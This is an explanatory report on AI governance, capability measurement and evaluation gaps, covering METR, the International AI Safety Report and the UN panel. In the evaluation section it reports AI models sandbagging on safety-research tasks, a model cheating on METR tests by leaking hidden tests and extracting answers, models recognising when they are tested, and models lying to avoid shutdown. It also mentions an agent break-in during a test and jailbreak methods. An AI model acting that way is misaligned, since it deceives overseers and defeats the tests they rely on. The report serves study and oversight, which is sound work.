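# Is AI governance keeping pace with AI capabilities? Evidence gaps and the rules in the EU, China and the G7

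## What keeping pace means and how fast AI is changing

AI governance is the set of laws, standards, company commitments and public institutions that societies use to try to limit harm from artificial intelligence. Much of the recent work concerns general-purpose AI, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The same system may write text, write code and operate a computer. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and a small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An agent is a model that a company lets pursue a goal over many steps, opening files and running programs as it goes.

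Governance takes several forms. Binding law, such as the European Union's AI Act, sets duties and penalties for breaching them. A code of practice explains how companies can meet a broader legal duty, which applies whether or not they sign the code. Under a voluntary framework, such as the reporting scheme of the G7's Hiroshima Process, companies make promises or answer questions and face no legal penalty if they fall short. Governments also test models, usually with the developer's agreement, through bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management was still voluntary in early 2026, although a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal requirements.

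Asking whether governance keeps pace means comparing how fast AI capabilities, evidence about risk and rules change. Capabilities change when a developer finishes a new model. Evidence changes when researchers get access to a model, design a study and observe what happens in use. Rules change when a legislature, an agency or a group of companies agrees on new text. A country that legislates quickly may still regulate the wrong thing if its evidence is poor. It may also have excellent evidence but no legal means of using it.

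### The time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI models can do, developed the time horizon, one of the most widely quoted measures of AI capability. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long they take a skilled person. At that rate, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may finish in minutes.

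METR's researchers combined three sets of tasks to cover a wide range of difficulty. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, one set held 66 single steps of software work that take a person between one second and 30 seconds, while another held problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. METR hired programmers and timed them. One task, to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics chips, takes a human about eight hours, Understanding AI reports. The researchers then ran each model on the tasks and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

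$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the time a human takes to do the task, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon, $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When $t$ equals $h$, the expression inside $\sigma$ is zero, so the probability of success is one half.

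By this measure, GPT-2, from 2019, could complete tasks of about two seconds, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, tasks of about three hours. A few months later, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours and 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. In 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached "at least 16 hours".

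METR originally estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year, as Semafor's *Large language models improving exponentially, report finds* (2025) reported. The researchers noted at the time that the pace might have risen in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months. That guess was based on six data points, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*. After adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones, METR estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). The UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80% horizon in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026).

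The difference between doubling every seven months and every four becomes large over the time it can take to make a law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024, about 40 months later. Over 40 months, horizons grow roughly 50-fold if they double every seven months and about a thousandfold if they double every four.

The time horizons in this series depend heavily on the success rate required. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was nearly five hours at 50% but 27 minutes at 80%, and a 50% success rate is too low for most work. METR also has too few long tasks to measure the most capable models precisely. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take a human 16 hours or more, so the confidence interval for Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. When the record stood at 12 hours, Fox wrote in *The METR Chart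 and Exponential AI Progress*, "We've just lost our yardstick." In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Evidence written for policymakers goes out of date just as quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a human about half an hour, close to METR's 80% figure for Claude Opus 4.5. Only months later, the figure for Mythos Preview was about four hours.

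### A steadier-looking index

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, combines many tests to get around the ceiling of any single one. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so two models can be compared even if they never took the same tests. The units are arbitrary; Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130. Progress on this scale looks linear. Epoch puts the rise at 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

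The straight line on the ECI and the exponential curve in time horizons largely show the same trend in different units. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 to 16 points a year, the time horizon would double about three times a year, or once every four months, which matches the AI Security Institute's estimate. Steady growth on the index should therefore not reassure lawmakers.

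### What two companies' internal data add

Public indexes cover released models, but developers use stronger ones internally before release. In autumn 2026, outsiders got two unusually detailed views of that internal work, based on different measurements.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns the pace at which one company's models improve. METR's team worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October, including benchmark results for unreleased models and figures on computing power, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. The central measurement came from Anthropic's own variant of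 the ECI, on which scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration, and tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it. Both the size and the cause are open to dispute. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the gain.

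A doubling at one company can therefore coexist with a steady public index. Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that speeds up the building of better AI) that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one step at Mythos. The case for acceleration is much stronger when unreleased models are included. An authority that watches only released products would learn of such a change late.

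It would also struggle to check the claim. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR did say that the company's August public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This is a clear case of information asymmetry, in which developers know things about their systems that governments and outside researchers do not.

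OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures how much of the company's own research work its coding agents can finish without help. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Part of the rise may also reflect changes in which tasks staff handed over as the agents improved. Researchers used agents more heavily too, and the median researcher's daily usage in October was worth $2,400 at list prices. However, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that such activity does not establish faster scientific progress.

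Naam uses such company data to dispute the benchmark trends. He calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, a figure he adjusted upward, and about nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from the ECI are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Some of that gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while a specialist who knows the field may be up to ten times faster. Correcting for the full factor of ten would still leave the benchmark figures three to four times too high for this kind of work. Naam's objection is a good reason to distrust the absolute length of any horizon, but it casts less doubt on the upward trend, since OpenAI's own success rates on longer tasks more than doubled in seven months.

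### Why a higher score is not the same as a higher risk

A benchmark score measures whether a model can do certain tasks under test conditions, which is an imperfect guide to how it behaves in use. Harm also depends on who can access the model, what permissions users give it, which safeguards are in place and how well potential victims can defend themselves. A model's average score may rise because it has improved at geometry, which does not help an attacker. Risk can also grow while every score stays the same, for instance when a company connects an existing model to thousands of corporate networks.

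People easily confuse rapid growth in AI capabilities with present danger. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, lists METR's finding about Anthropic among the warnings that AI is "slipping out of human control". METR drew a narrower conclusion on the same day. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models it had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In their view, the same models showed both rapid growth and low present danger. This judgement does not cover the models Anthropic trained afterwards.

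The best reason to watch the speed anyway comes from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who wrote in a reply to METR that the rate of acceleration "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase" (reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That seems right as a claim about time. A safety test on a model that handles one-hour tasks is weak evidence about a successor that handles eight-hour tasks, and if task length doubles every four months, that successor arrives within a year. An authority can use the growth rate to decide how often to reassess models, but not to predict what it will find.

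### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

People worried about law trailing technology long before general-purpose AI. Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert gave this concern its usual name in their 2011 collection, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight: The Pacing Problem*. The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the law and institutions that govern it. Marchant, a legal scholar, traced it to two causes. Lawmakers write statutes for the technology of their day, as if it would not change, and the institutions that could update those statutes (legislatures, agencies and courts) have become slower. Better drafting can help with statutes that age badly, but not with a parliament's inability to pass amendments.

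David Collingridge described a deeper difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can still change its course easily but cannot foresee which harms will matter. Later the harms are clear, but industries, jobs and habits depend on the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive. He cited a British royal commission from the early days of motoring, whose members thought dust from untarred roads was the car's most serious problem. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI, between acting on thin evidence and waiting while risks grow.

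The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma are easy to confuse. A legislature that could pass any law overnight would have solved the pacing problem, but it would still face Collingridge's dilemma because it would not know what rules to write. When adoption is fast, it also has little time to learn before the technology becomes entrenched. AI already shows signs of entrenchment. At least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week by early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, and developers had announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres.

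Collingridge thought control was possible, but he doubted that forecasting would improve enough to help. He advised decision-makers to prefer choices whose errors can be found quickly and reversed easily. If regulators follow that advice, they can keep pace without a new statute for every new model. A duty to test for dangerous capabilities before release can remain suitable through many doublings of the time horizon, but a fixed threshold, such as an amount of training computation above which duties apply, may become outdated within a few years unless someone has the authority to change it.

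### Four questions for each jurisdiction

The comparison of jurisdictions uses four questions.

1. Do the rules cover the capability? A law may reach chatbots on sale to the public and miss a more capable model that a company uses only for its own research, as Anthropic did with the models METR examined.
2. Can the authority see it? METR saw Anthropic's data by invitation, and Anthropic decided what METR could publish. An authority with a legal right to documents, test results and incident reports stands on firmer ground, provided it employs people who can interpret them.
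3. Can the authority act? Powers range from publishing a warning, through fines, to stopping a release. They count only if officials can use them before the harm spreads, so staff and procedure matter as much as the text of the statute.
4. Can the rules be revised in time? Here the yardstick is months. Some laws let an agency update technical details without a new vote. Kornbluh proposes going further, with statutory deadlines for regulators and default rules that take effect automatically when a regulator misses one.

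A good answer to one question does not make up for a bad answer to another. For example, the power to order a model off the market is of little use to an authority that learns what the model can do from news reports.

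## Gaps in the evidence identified by the International AI Safety Report

To answer those four questions, an authority needs to know what AI models can do, how often they cause harm and whether safeguards work. The *International AI Safety Report* is the main international attempt to gather that evidence, and each of its sections on a risk includes a passage on what researchers still do not know. Governments mandated the report at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England. The UK government commissioned it, and its secretariat is based in the UK AI Security Institute, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

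Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner, chairs the Report and leads a writing team of more than 30 people. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to a panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, and to senior academic advisers, companies and civil society groups. The published list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States, home to most of the leading developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the industry reviewers, so companies could comment on findings about their own products, but the writers keep full discretion over the text.

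The Report makes no policy recommendations. It may conclude that nobody knows whether a safeguard works, but it leaves governments to decide whether to require that safeguard. The second edition appeared on 3 February 2026 and draws on evidence published before December 2025. It is narrower than the first because Bengio and colleagues limited it to "emerging risks", which arise from the most capable models, and left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects.

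### The evidence dilemma

The evidence dilemma arises because AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act early may adopt measures that do not work or do harm, and these measures can become entrenched. If they wait for conclusive evidence, society may remain exposed to serious risks.

In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had to decide how to release new models without knowing whether they would help novices make biological weapons. All three released them with stronger safeguards. This meant needless refusals for some legitimate biologists if the danger was not real, but waiting for proof could have meant waiting for an attack if it was. The companies could accept this uncertainty fairly easily because a developer can loosen a filter within days, whereas a legislature may need years to correct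 the same kind of mistake.

Bengio and colleagues describe some gaps that waiting will not fill, although the dilemma is sometimes taken as an argument for patience. They group ten challenges into four categories: gaps in scientific understanding, information asymmetries, market failures, and problems of institutional design and coordination. In their account, scientific gaps and information asymmetries create the dilemma, while market failures and institutional problems would persist even if the evidence were good.

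### Four reasons why evidence is scarce or hard to use

Gaps in scientific understanding begin with training. A developer who wants an accurate and helpful assistant may train a language model to predict the next word in a text, but those goals only partly overlap. Developers then add safety training, which may not work on unfamiliar inputs. For example, users can sometimes get around a model's safeguards by writing in a language that was rare in its training data.

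Researchers also cannot reliably explain why a model produces a particular output. A large model spreads information across billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, which makes it hard to isolate the part responsible for a given behaviour. In older safety-critical industries, engineers often have to show that a system meets a numerical reliability target. Computer scientists cannot yet give comparable assurances that an AI model will avoid a specific harmful behaviour, which makes it harder to write testing standards or assign liability. The third scientific challenge, called the evaluation gap, is that tests done before release do not reliably predict how a model performs, or what risk it poses, in real use.

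More research should narrow these gaps, but perhaps not fast enough, because developers may replace a model before researchers finish a careful study of it.

Information asymmetries are different because the evidence often exists but outsiders cannot see it. Developers usually disclose little about their training data. They have legitimate reasons, such as protecting intellectual property and security, but secrecy can hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. It also makes safety harder to assess. Experiments have shown that developers can keep a model from learning about biological threats by filtering its training data, but an auditor who cannot inspect the data has to guess from the model's behaviour whether the developer did so.

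High costs make the problem worse. Developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a leading model, an amount that has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. If that continues, the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Few independent researchers could afford to repeat such a run to check a developer's claims, although they can study open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Waiting will not solve this problem, but governments can reduce it by requiring developers to disclose information. Several jurisdictions had begun to do so by early 2026, too recently for Bengio and colleagues to judge how useful the information would be.

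The third category in the International AI Safety Report is market failure, in which companies have too little incentive to prevent harm to other people. When someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent, the victim suffers psychological and social harm that the product's price does not reflect. Competition also discourages caution, since a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Governments that see AI as a strategic asset face a similar trade-off when they compete with other countries.

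Liability law could make companies pay for more of the harm they cause. However, a victim may struggle to show whether the model's developer, the company that built an application on it, the business that deployed the application or the person who used it was at fault. Agents that act with little supervision make this harder. Better measurement alone would not remove the market failure, because a company could know how much harm its product does to strangers and still have little financial reason to prevent it.

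One problem of institutional design and coordination is that legislation is slow. For example, lawmakers have set thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model, but developers have found that they can also improve results by letting a model use more computing power while it works on an answer. A model below the threshold may therefore become more capable than lawmakers expected when they set it.

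Because many organisations rely on the same few models, a fault in one model can affect hospitals, banks and schools at the same time, and no single sectoral regulator sees all of those uses. Switching to another supplier may not help much, because models that different companies developed separately seem to process information in similar ways.

Most countries also have to govern systems built abroad. In 2024, 64.5% of the models that Epoch AI classed as notable came from the United States and 24.2% from China. International coordination could stop companies from moving to wherever the rules are weakest. But negotiations can be slow, and common rules leave countries less room to experiment, which is one way to produce evidence.

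### What is unknown about managing the risks

Governments and companies have acted despite these gaps. By early 2026, the EU, China and the G7 had each produced a new instrument for managing the risks of general-purpose AI, and 12 companies had published or updated Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, their plans for assessing and limiting severe risks as models improve. The International AI Safety Report found little evidence on how well these measures work.

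One gap is that researchers lack good ways to measure how severe emerging risks are, how common they are and when they will materialise. For example, many cases of AI-assisted fraud, blackmail and intimate imagery are on record, but systematic data on their prevalence are limited. Without such data, regulators can use individual cases to show that a harm exists, but not that it is growing or that a new rule has reduced it. More research is especially needed in Asia, Africa and Latin America, where many countries are digitising rapidly.

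There is also little evidence that safeguards work outside the laboratory. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, attribute this partly to the speed of development, which leaves researchers little time to test safeguards under realistic conditions. They do report laboratory results for prompt injection attacks, in which an attacker gives a model inputs designed to get around its safeguards. Developers' own figures showed that attackers with ten attempts still succeeded about half the time, although the rate had been falling.

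That figure is strong evidence that the safeguards are imperfect, but a poor measure of the harm they prevent. It leaves out how many people attempt an attack, how many give up after a refusal and how many turn to an open-weight model, whose safeguards are easier to remove. Researchers would need data on real use to estimate these numbers, and the companies hold most of that data.

It is also unclear whether companies keep their voluntary commitments. Most safety frameworks are recent, public information about them is scarce and no standard external audit exists. A study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had fulfilled them unevenly. When a developer decides before a release that the remaining risk is acceptable, there is no established way to check that decision. Even if a framework is strict, outsiders may therefore have no way to know whether the company followed it.

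Finally, the International AI Safety Report concludes that evidence is lacking on how to encourage or enforce the adoption of existing safeguards across the different organisations that develop and use AI, including small and medium-sized companies. One survey of 375 specialised AI tools for biology found that only 3% had any safeguards.

This last gap is the biggest problem for governments that prefer to wait for evidence before regulating, because evidence on whether a legal duty changes what companies do has to come from places that impose one. If every legislature waited for proof that AI rules work, none would get it. This is a reason to try some rules early and measure their effects, but it does not show which rules to try.

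### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

Researchers cannot establish how much AI has changed the overall number and severity of cyberattacks, though they have plenty of evidence that attackers use it. Criminals and state-linked groups both do, and in November 2025 one developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the work of an intrusion.

Identity-based attacks rose by 32% in the first half of 2025. AI may have contributed, but so may better detection or other changes in criminal behaviour. Analysts can rarely separate these causes using incident reports, because nobody can observe the same attackers working without AI. It is also uncertain whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. A tool that finds a software flaw can help a criminal exploit it or help the owner repair it first, so broadly restricting such tools could weaken defence.

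Test results give some indication of an AI system's skill at a particular task, but they do not show how often real cyberattacks succeed. In a competition run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. Another system placed in the top 3% of a contest at high-school level but solved no problems in a professional one.

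Legal and security limits make it hard to measure how much AI models could help someone develop biological weapons. Uplift studies compare how well people perform a task with an AI model and without one, for example using only the internet. The most informative study would test actual weapons work, but it could breach national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention, and publishing the results could help an attacker. Researchers therefore use harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Relevant government data are often classified.

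Evidence on whether AI would help someone carry out a biological attack is mixed. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures, but an attacker would still need equipment, controlled materials and the ability to carry out complex procedures. Early studies of how much AI helps people with such work found little or no effect. A more recent one found that models without the relevant safeguards gave substantial help with tasks chosen as stand-ins for the dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues caution that larger studies are needed, and that the earlier ones had small samples, possibly unrepresentative participants and models that soon became outdated.

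Experts also disagree about whether AI mainly helps novices or makes trained biologists more efficient. Safeguards on popular chatbots are the obvious priority in the first case, while specialised tools, which are often harder to control, deserve more attention in the second. One study rated 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of that group were fully open source. Researchers may develop better substitute experiments over time, but the legal and ethical limits on studying real weapons development will remain.

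### Key Updates between annual editions

The first edition of the Report came out in January 2025. A short First Key Update on new capabilities and their risks followed in October, so that policymakers would not have to wait for the next edition. In AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, Bengio explained that capabilities had continued to change rapidly over those nine months and that shared understanding of risks and safety measures had to keep up. The Second Key Update, published in November, covered safeguards and risk management.

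An annual publication cycle is slow when time horizons may grow eightfold between editions. Governance can also change quickly. The number of companies with safety frameworks more than doubled during 2025, which the January edition could not have included.

Interim updates bring published studies to policymakers sooner, but they do not reduce the time needed to carry out the studies. AAP's press release *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* reported the new number of company frameworks within the year, but added that their effectiveness in practice remained uncertain. It may take years to find out whether the frameworks prevent harm, much longer than the days needed to count them.

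### The UN scientific panel

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a second international body to assess the evidence. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity, and a mandate to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. It released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). According to the United Nations (2026) press release, the report's main warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities.

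The Panel's agreement with the *International AI Safety Report* is weaker confirmation than it may appear, because the two draw on much of the same research and some of the same people. Bengio co-chairs the Panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and at least two other members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the Report. The Panel contributes more through the questions it adds.

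Its most important addition is that most research on AI's effects describes rich, English-speaking settings. Economic studies are skewed towards advanced economies, large companies and formal jobs. Models are more likely to produce unsafe answers in languages with little training data than in English. Safeguards may also miss local forms of misuse, such as a scam in East Africa that relies on mobile payments and a local language. The studies in the Report may therefore tell a government there little about the risks to its own citizens.

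Findings about AI's effect on employment in one country may not hold in another. Among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, employment has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. Bengio and colleagues had already described the early employment evidence as mixed. The Panel treats the difference as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. This is plausible, but the studies may also differ in the groups and periods they cover.

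The Panel says that companies largely design the tests of their own models, and that government experts mainly receive the results developers choose to share. It contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which undergo independent assessment. It also points to a shortage of people who could assess AI this way, since most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to understand rapid changes in the field.

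The Panel and the Report describe the evidence dilemma with different emphasis. The Panel warns that evidence may arrive too late to guide decisions, but its definition leaves out the downside of acting too early, which is half of the dilemma in the Report. Read alone, the Panel's version might seem like a simple argument for speed. The Panel calls the dilemma serious but "not insurmountable", and points to better tests, techniques for examining the inside of models and monitoring after release.

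The Panel also describes deception by AI models in stronger terms than Bengio and colleagues did in February. They wrote that models showed rudimentary forms of it in particular laboratory settings and usually failed in basic ways or were caught. The Panel states that deception is increasingly observed in practice, but its example is models that lie and cheat to avoid being shut down, and its executive summary describes this kind of behaviour as occurring in the laboratory. The two groups seem to disagree more about wording than about evidence.

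As with the International AI Safety Report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI intends to publish between its annual reports. According to the web page for its *Preliminary Report*, the Panel will release briefs on fast-moving issues before its next annual report, which will inform a second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027.

### How one judgement on loss of control has aged

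Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is either extremely costly or impossible. Some experts think this could end in human extinction, while others consider it implausible. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose such a risk. They added that researchers had too few detailed accounts of how it might happen, could not say at what capability level safeguards should become mandatory, and had a limited understanding of how different capabilities might combine.

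One reason for that judgement was that agents could not work alone for long. They reliably failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. This reason is now the most outdated, because the longest time horizon that METR had measured more than tripled within months of the Report's cut-off for evidence. Agents still failed often on tasks of that length, but extended independent work no longer looks out of reach.

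The International AI Safety Report had also found no documented case of an AI system carrying out a complete real-world cyberattack without human help. That finding is hard to maintain after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test.

The evidence on whether AI systems could copy themselves to other computers and keep running was already old when the Report appeared. It included tests of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did well at obtaining computing power but were less consistent at other steps. OpenAI and Anthropic had both released more capable models by then, so the results are only weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

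Even so, the central judgement has not been disproved. A break-in by agents is a serious failure of control, but it meets the Report's definition of loss of control only if regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. METR's agreement that Anthropic's mid-July models posed low catastrophic risk also fits the judgement, but a review of one company cannot replace a new assessment of the whole field.

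By late 2026, it was reasonable to say that no known system had escaped human control in this sense, but much less safe to say that systems lacked the relevant capabilities. When the Report came out, Bengio told Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*) that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". The new findings included early signs that models could recognise when they were being tested. If a model can do that, its failure to show a dangerous ability in a test is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability.

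## Why tests before release do not settle how dangerous a model is

Before a model is released, test results are most of the evidence an authority has about how dangerous it is. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing became harder during 2025. They give three reasons for the "evaluation gap" between testing before release and real use: tests may not measure what they are meant to measure, scores do not predict how models behave after release, and no set of tests anticipates every failure. Models that recognise when they are being tested are also part of this gap.

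### Where the errors come from

Many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, which a model can sometimes answer through a shortcut without having the skill being tested, so its score is too high. Scores can also be too low, because models sometimes perform worse in tests than elsewhere. Researchers call this sandbagging and have observed it in experiments. OpenAI found a related pattern in GPT-6 Astra. The model met about 16% of the hidden criteria on coding tasks presented as capabilities work, but about 10% on matching tasks presented as safety research. According to Zvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, an OpenAI researcher said there was no evidence that the model did this strategically. Even so, a tester who had used only the safety version would have underestimated the model's skill.

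Even an accurate score may be a poor guide to how a model behaves with real users. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, language models trained to sound warm and empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. In a medical setting, models with strong scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

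Testers also cannot try everything. Researchers have bypassed safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. The problem grows when models work alone for long periods. Zvi reports that OpenAI gave some staff limited access to an internal model built for such work and saw unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had missed. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and let staff use the model again. OpenAI concluded that a test should match real use in the length and mix of its tasks, but it learned what to test for by watching the model in use.

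### METR's suite runs out of hard tasks

To estimate a model's 50% time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually completes and longer ones that it usually fails. Its suite has only five tasks of 16 hours or more, so a very capable model fails few tasks. A handful of results can then change the estimate substantially.

A second difficulty is that models can cheat on the tests. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated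 these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

At 11.3 hours, Sol would be roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both. That interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years because leaving out the attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

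None of the three treatments is clearly right for judging danger. A model that steals the answer to a long task has not shown that it can do the task, so counting the attempt as a success exaggerates its skill at software work. But finding and exploiting a flaw in a computer system is a dangerous skill, and METR's standard method counts such an attempt as a failure.

METR did not regard any of the figures as robust. It still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgement on the long-term trend in capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. The judgement was reasonable, but relying on the trend gives weak protection against a model that departs from it. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement that let OpenAI review the published text, and it warned readers not to treat the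 evaluation as formal oversight.

METR's measurements were imprecise even for models well within the suite's range. For the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes, with a nearly fivefold interval from 75 to 350 minutes.

Building harder tests helps only for a while. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a simulated company network that a model has to break into. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it the first time the institute used it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that both succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt. The test went from too hard to too easy between two generations of models, so it cannot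 show how far the newer models' abilities exceed what it requires.

AISI called the result "a floor, not a ceiling" for the models' capabilities. The result is less clear as a measure of danger to real companies. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks, and no human defenders watched the network. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He also noted that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

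### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Biology offers a rare chance to compare test scores with what people can do with a model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main laboratory techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to have access to the internet alone.

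The participants worked without guidance in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks modelled the steps needed to make a virus from its known genetic sequence. To find out whether the novices could carry out the steps, the researchers supplied a laboratory and materials but no protocols. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

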